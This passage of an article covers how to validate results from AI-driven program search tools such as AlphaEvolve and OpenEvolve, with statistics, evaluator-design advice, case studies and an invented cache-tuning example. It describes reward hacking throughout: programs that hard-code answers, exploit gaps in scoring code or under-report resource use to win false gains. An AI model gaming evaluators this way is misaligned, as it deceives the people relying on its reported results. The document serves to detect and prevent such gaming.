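| Group of 20 | Apparent hits | Hit rate | Estimated true rate |
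|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring candidates | 8 | 40% | 37.5% |
| Random candidates from the same search | 4 | 20% | 12.5% |
| Molecules chosen by a simple baseline | 6 | 30% | 25% |
| Molecules known not to bind | 2 | 10% | 0% |

The last group shows that the laboratory test gives false positives about 10% of the time. If it also detects 90% of real binders, then

true rate = (apparent rate − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10)

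which gives the final column. The random group shows that only about one in eight of the search's proposals works, so 40% greatly overstates the quality of a typical candidate. The baseline group shows that a simpler method would have achieved most of the top group's success. Testing these groups doesn't lower the 40%, but it prevents readers from crediting all of it to the search. Keeping the groups hidden from the staff also stops them from repeating failed tests only for the molecules they expect to work.

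With 20 molecules per group, these estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for 8 hits out of 20 is about 19% to 64%, and the difference between 8 hits and 6 could easily be due to chance. If the true hit rates were 40% and 30%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 350 molecules per group. A team that can run only 80 tests and just wants a molecule that works should use them all on the highest-scoring candidates. If it wants to claim that its search is better than a simpler method, it has to use some of those tests for controls.

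## Building the checks into tools for domain experts

Few engineers or scientists who use AI search know every check in the earlier sections, and fewer have time to run them all by hand. Software can run them on every candidate, but it lacks the field-specific knowledge needed to recognise absurd results. A useful tool has to collect that knowledge from the expert and turn it into tests.

Asking an expert "What should we test?" may not get far, because people often recognise a bad result only when they see one. Narrower questions are easier to answer:

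- What result would you refuse to believe? The answer sets a limit, such as a chemical yield of 100%.
- What could change without affecting the right answer? Renumbering the cities on a map shouldn't make a route planner's routes any longer, which gives a robustness test.
- Which mistake would cost the most? A hospital may accept slightly longer waits but never a night shift without a nurse, so the tool should check the night shift in every schedule.
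- Which cases can you already solve? These provide known answers for testing the evaluator.

For each test, the tool should then show the expert an example that fails and ask whether it should fail. An expert might say that the order of deliveries in a list doesn't matter, but it does when the planner has to respond to each request as it arrives instead of seeing the whole list in advance.

Some goals are hard to state at all. For these, Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* suggests showing an expert pairs of outputs, asking which is better, and fitting a logistic regression to the answers:

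probability that the expert prefers a to b = 1 / (1 + exp(−[v(a) − v(b)]))

Here v is a weighted sum of measurable features. Suppose the outputs are school timetables, and the fitted formula subtracts 0.5 for each gap in a teacher's day and 0.2 for each early start. A timetable with two gaps and five early starts has a value of −2.0, and one with four gaps and one early start has −2.2. The expert should prefer the first about 55% of the time.

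The search can use v as its score, because v takes almost no compute and is always the same for a given timetable. But the formula is only as reliable as the comparisons it is based on. A search might remove every gap by cancelling lunch, which none of the original timetables did, so the expert should also compare some timetables from late in the search.

### What Google's service does and what it leaves to the user

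Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026). The service proposes programs and stores them with their scores, but users write the evaluator and run it on machines they choose. That suits companies with data they can't share. It also leaves most of the checks to the user, as Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* and *AlphaEvolve API reference* show.

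| Step | Who carries it out |
|---|---|
| Check that markers around the editable code are in order | Google's service |
| Match each score to the right program | Google's service |
| Store the code and scores of every candidate | Google's service |
| Scan candidates for forbidden operations | User |
| Confirm that the code outside the markers is unchanged | User |
| Run each program twice on the same input and compare the outputs | User |
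| Stop programs that take too long and question those that finish too soon | User |
| Keep the scoring code in a file the model can't see | User |
| Test the evaluator with deliberately broken programs | User |
| Test the winner on held-out data | User |

Google's service also screens its inputs for unsafe content, which has nothing to do with false gains.

Some of the user's steps need an expert's judgement. Google Cloud warns that a program that finishes in microseconds has probably hard-coded the answer, but a few microseconds may be enough for a small sorting task. The expert can estimate the least work a program needs to do to solve the task without hard-coding the answer, and set the runtime threshold from that.

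The five-step workflow in Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* ends with the user putting the best program from the results directly into their own system. The advice to validate winners on held-out data is on other pages, so a user in a hurry could miss it.

Google Cloud also recommends fixing the random numbers so that a program always gets the same score. This makes faults easier to reproduce, but the winning program still needs a test with new numbers, in case it only suits the chosen ones. For example, the search for short routes in Google Cloud's introductory tutorial uses five fixed maps of 50 cities, and testing the winner on five new maps would take almost no extra effort.

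The tutorial's markers stop the search from rewriting the scoring code, but they protect the metric less than the tutorial suggests, because candidates can still exploit gaps in that code, as the one-transaction scheduler did. The tutorial also runs candidates with Python's exec function, which doesn't by itself isolate them from the program that scores them. That is acceptable for a first exercise, but a serious search should run its candidates in a separate process.

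Google gives two recommendations for scoring incorrect programs that seem to conflict, but a scoring rule can follow both. One page recommends treating correctness as a hard requirement, so that a wrong program gets a failing score however fast it is. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, because a program that passes four tests out of five is closer to working than one that passes none. If correct programs always score between 0 and 1, an incorrect program can score −1 plus the share of tests it passes. Passing four out of five then gives −0.2, so the search can rank failures without placing any of them above a correct program.

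The same idea applies to secondary scores. For a program that plays in tournaments, Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* suggests

score = matches won + w × share of available points

with w below 1, so that points only break ties. If w were 2, a program with five wins and 90% of the points would score 6.8 and outrank one with six wins and 30% of the points, which would score 6.6. The search would then favour programs that pile up points and lose matches.

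Users should also note which language model wrote their candidates. Under Google's published schedule, the default model changes three times between 30 June and 26 October 2026. Each experiment keeps the model it started with, but a user who repeats a search a month later may get a stronger one, which could find flaws the earlier model missed.

Google supplies six sets of instructions, called skills, that let a coding assistant guide a user through the process. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* lists skills for designing the experiment, monitoring it and handling the work afterwards. The skills support only Python so far. It would be natural for the assistant to ask the expert the questions above at the design stage and to insist on a held-out test at the final stage.

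### Open-source tools

OpenEvolve's users supply their own evaluator too. It can return several measures and written comments as well as a total score, so users can build many of the earlier checks into it. Pelleriti and colleagues built EvoReplay on SkyDiscover, another open framework for such searches. Besides retuning constants and resending prompts, EvoReplay converts logs from different search systems into one table that lists each edit with its parent, prompt and change in score. Users can also have a second language model sort the edits by type without running the search again.

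These features explain where a score came from, but they don't check whether it is valid. EvoReplay reruns programs with their original evaluator, so a program that exploited a flaw in the evaluator would get its high score again. The analysis also needs complete records, and Pelleriti and colleagues left out runs whose programs they couldn't rerun. Anyone who might want such an analysis should save every program, prompt and evaluator version from the start, not just the scores.

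### What experts found when they used these tools

*Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (Brown, He and colleagues, 2025) describes using OpenEvolve to look for bijections, rules that pair each object in one set with exactly one object in another. Mathematicians want a bijection that explains why the two sets are the same size. The evaluator could only run each program on small sets and measure how close it came to a complete pairing. One problem used sets of 14 objects, which can be completely paired in 14! (about 87 billion) ways, and all of them would get full marks.

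Some programs listed both sets in full and matched the objects by their positions in the lists. The researchers prohibited this, but on another problem a program then got a near-perfect score by searching through possible partners for each object. Any mathematician would reject both methods, but the researchers found it hard to predict such loopholes.

A time limit on larger cases might have caught both. The number of grid paths grows from 14 at size 4 to about 9.7 million at size 15, so listing or searching through them soon becomes impractical, while a direct rule only has to process one path of 30 steps at size 15. An expert's objection that "this is just a search" can therefore be turned into an easy test, though a fast way of calculating list positions would still pass it.

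The team also had a language model score each program for cheating, simplicity and how well it matched its own description. When the same model scored the same program repeatedly, its scores covered the whole possible range, which made them hard to use. For example, a cheating program might get 1.0 from the automatic tests and 0 from the model, while an honest program gets 0.6 from the tests and anything from 0 to 1 from the model. If the model's score has a weight of 20%, the cheating program gets 0.80 overall and always beats the honest one, which gets at most 0.68. If the weight is 50%, the cheating program gets 0.50 and the honest one gets anything from 0.30 to 0.80, so the result depends on random variation in the model's score.

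Brown and colleagues conclude that language models are better used as filters that remove cheating programs. The scores were inconsistent, so such a filter should probably take several votes. They also think an expert has to inspect the top programs periodically during the search. OpenEvolve found the known bijection for one problem after 60 iterations and failed on the other two, one of which was an open question. A run of 200 iterations cost about $10, but setting up a new problem took at least a few hours, so the expert's time is likely to cost more than the search.

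The evaluator was easier to define in *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (2026), in which Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues at NVIDIA built their own search tool and used it on two problems in radio reception. One was to decode a signal without pilots, the known symbols that transmitters normally include so that the receiver can measure how the radio channel distorts the data. The evaluator compared each program's error rate with that of a standard receiver and measured the program's running time. The agents could call the evaluator but not edit it.

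The researchers' knowledge of radio helped them choose a good held-out test. They ran the search on one model of a radio channel and tested the winner on two others, one with a direct line of sight to the transmitter and one without. The new receiver matched a neural network's data rate on both, so it was not merely fitted to the peculiarities of the first channel. On the other problem, the team tuned the competing algorithms with the same software it used to tune its own, which made the comparison fairer.

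Each search took about four days on 16 GPUs and cost about $2,500 in model fees. Aït Aoudia and colleagues haven't measured how much results vary between searches. They suggest adding a validation tool that only detects overfitting, so that the search can stop refining overfitted algorithms. Testing the final result would then require a third dataset.

The Berkeley systems group also treats the evaluator as central to its method. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AI-driven research as generating diverse solutions and then verifying them, which works only if the verification is reliable. The sequel, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng and colleagues), tests three open frameworks on ten research problems and offers advice on specifying a problem, evaluating candidates and giving feedback. The group's overfitted rules for cheap cloud machines show why the evaluator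 needs varied workloads from the start.

### An illustration: a new rule for a cache

The following example shows how one tool could combine these checks. The engineer, the service and all the measurements are invented.

An engineer looks after a cache that holds equal-sized blocks of data for a storage service in five regions. When the cache is full, it discards the block that has gone longest without a request, a rule known as LRU. About 20% of requests miss the cache and go to slow storage. The tool begins with questions:

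| Question | Engineer's answer | Resulting test |
|---|---|---|
| What should improve? | Fewer requests should reach slow storage | The score is the drop in the miss rate compared with LRU |
| What would be impossible? | Beating a rule that knows all future requests | Reject any program with a lower miss rate than that rule |
| What shouldn't matter? | The blocks' identification numbers | Renumber the blocks and expect the same miss rate |
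| Which failures are costly? | Slow decisions, or a very bad day in one region | Limit the decision time, and flag any day more than 1 percentage point worse than LRU |
| Where else might you use the rule? | In a fifth region with different customers | Keep that region out of the search |

The rule that knows the future misses 14% of requests, so no program can gain more than 6 points.

**Testing the evaluator.** Before the search, the tool submits programs whose correct scores the engineer knows. In one case, small enough to work out by hand, the cache holds two blocks and the requests are A, B, C, A, B. LRU misses all five, because it discards A just before the second request for A, then B just before the second request for B. The rule that uses future requests discards B to make room for C, so A is still in the cache when it is requested again, and the rule misses only four.

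A copy of LRU must show no gain, and a program that never discards anything must fail. The tool also submits a version of LRU that under-reports its bookkeeping data, the flaw that caused misleading results in *Vulcan*. This version gains 0.6 points, so the engineer changes the simulator to measure the data directly rather than rely on the program's report. An AI agent then spends an hour trying to exploit the evaluator, as Wang and colleagues' BenchJack does with benchmarks, and finds no other flaws.

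The engineer has eight weeks of request logs, and the tool locks some of those weeks away. It splits the logs by week because requests on the same day resemble one another, so a random split would put similar data on both sides.

| Logs | Use | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 to 5, four regions | Scoring candidates during the search | The model and the engineer |
| Week 6, four regions | Choosing between finalists | The engineer |
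| Weeks 7 and 8, all five regions | One final test | Nobody until the engineer has chosen a winner |

The tool keeps the last set where neither the model nor the engineer can open it, and records every attempt.

**Watching for disagreement.** At intervals, the tool also runs the best candidate on a test server with the real cache software. The engineer has set the tool in advance to pause the search if the score has risen by at least 0.5 points since the last check but the gain on the server has fallen.

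| Candidates so far | Gain in the simulator (points) | Gain on the test server (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 300 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 500 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 700 | 3.0 | 1.1 |

The alert comes at 700 candidates. The engineer reads the new program and finds that it discards blocks customers request in short bursts. In the simulator, a missing block arrives at once, so each burst causes only one miss. On the server, the block takes a few milliseconds to arrive, and every request for it in the meantime also misses. The engineer adds this delay to the simulator, rescores the archive and resumes the search.

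After the search has tried 1,500 candidates, the tool picks five high-scoring programs that work in different ways, with gains of 2.2 to 2.6 points on the search data. When it measures them again in week 6, the best gains 1.9 points, a much shorter program gains 1.8 and the others gain less than 1.3. The engineer had decided beforehand to take the shortest program within 0.2 points of the best, so she chooses the one that gained 1.8. The tool runs that program on the locked logs only after this choice.

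The final report fits on one page:

| Question | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule beat LRU in the four known regions? | 1.6 points fewer misses over 14 new days (95% interval 1.3 to 1.9) | Supported |
| Does it beat the best published rule, tuned on the same data? | 0.5 points fewer misses (0.2 to 0.8) | Supported |
| Does the gain exist outside the simulator? | 1.4 points on the test server | Supported |
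| Is it fast enough? | 0.9 microseconds per decision, with a limit of 2 | Passed |
| Does it help in the fifth region? | 0.4 points fewer misses (−0.3 to 1.1) | Unresolved |
| Would another search do as well? | Two of three runs gained more than 1 point | Partly supported |
| Can it handle a sudden surge in traffic? | The logs contain no surge | Not tested |
| Is the rule new? | Nobody has searched the literature | Not tested |

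Below the table, the report gives the number of candidates, the simulator's two flaws and the date the tool opened the locked logs. It also warns that the intervals were calculated as if the 14 days were independent, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

A gain of 1.6 points would cut the traffic to slow storage by about 8%. The engineer decides to try the rule on a random half of the servers in the four known regions and to keep LRU in the fifth. Since nobody has tested the rule during a surge, the trial includes an automatic switch back to LRU if the miss rate jumps.

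### Conflicts in the design

Feedback that helps the search also reveals information about the test. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* describes putting error logs and failure details into later prompts so that the model can learn from them. The cache tool gives the model this feedback only for the first five weeks of logs. Even for those weeks, a message can name the broken rule without describing the case. "The program exceeded the memory limit" is enough to prompt a repair, whereas the log name and block number might lead the model to write a special case for that block.

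Less feedback may not slow the search. Aït Aoudia and colleagues hid the scores of earlier programs from the agents that wrote new ones, because agents that saw the scores tended to make small edits instead of trying the idea they had been given.

The engineer can also leak information. After the alert, the engineer changed the simulator to match the test server, so later agreement between the two was weaker evidence than before. The engineer did not use the locked logs to make that change.

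People stop reading alarms if most of them are false. Suppose a tool applies 15 checks to every candidate, and each check wrongly flags 5% of honest programs, independently of the others. More than half of all honest programs would raise at least one alarm. Restricting the checks to new best candidates helps, but 30 honest ones would still raise about 22 false alarms. To expect fewer than one, the engineer would need either fewer checks or a false-alarm rate below about 0.2% per check. A sensible tool rejects definite violations without telling anyone, interrupts the engineer only for a few serious warnings, and saves the rest for the final report. It can set its thresholds by running the checks on ordinary programs the engineer already trusts.

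Strict filters can throw away the surprising discoveries that make a search worthwhile, so the tool should distinguish between impossible results and unexpected ones. A cache rule that scores higher than perfect knowledge of the future would allow is wrong, and the tool can reject it at once. One that gains 4 points when the best earlier rule gained 1 may be a breakthrough or an exploit. The tool can keep it from producing descendants until the engineer has read it, then restore it if it is sound. The engineer should also read a few rejected programs occasionally.

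Averaging all the checks into one "trust score" can hide a fatal failure. The one-transaction scheduler would probably pass a scan for forbidden operations, a comparison of the frozen code, a repeat run and a test on fresh workloads, and fail only the count of transactions. A tool that counted passes would give it four out of five. The cache report avoids this problem by listing each result separately and distinguishing checks that the rule passed from checks that nobody ran. If the tool needs a one-line summary, it can name the most serious failure or missing check.

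### Whether such tools help experts

The argument for these designs relies on developers' advice and researchers' accounts of their own projects. Neither Google Cloud's guidance nor the bijection and wireless studies include a test of whether experts with these diagnostics catch more false gains than experts without them.

A trial could test whether the diagnostic report helps engineers tell real gains from false ones. Researchers would collect winning programs, test them thoroughly to establish which gains were real, and ask engineers to judge them. Half of the engineers, chosen at random, would see the code and the scores, and the rest would also see the report. Researchers would mainly compare how many false gains each group accepted, how many real gains it rejected and how long it took. If the report raised the share of false gains that engineers caught from 60% to 80%, researchers would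 need about 80 judgements of false gains in each group to detect the difference reliably, and more if each engineer judged several programs.

The trial should include some false gains that pass every automatic check. Engineers who see a page of passed tests may read the code less carefully, and in those cases the report could do more harm than good.
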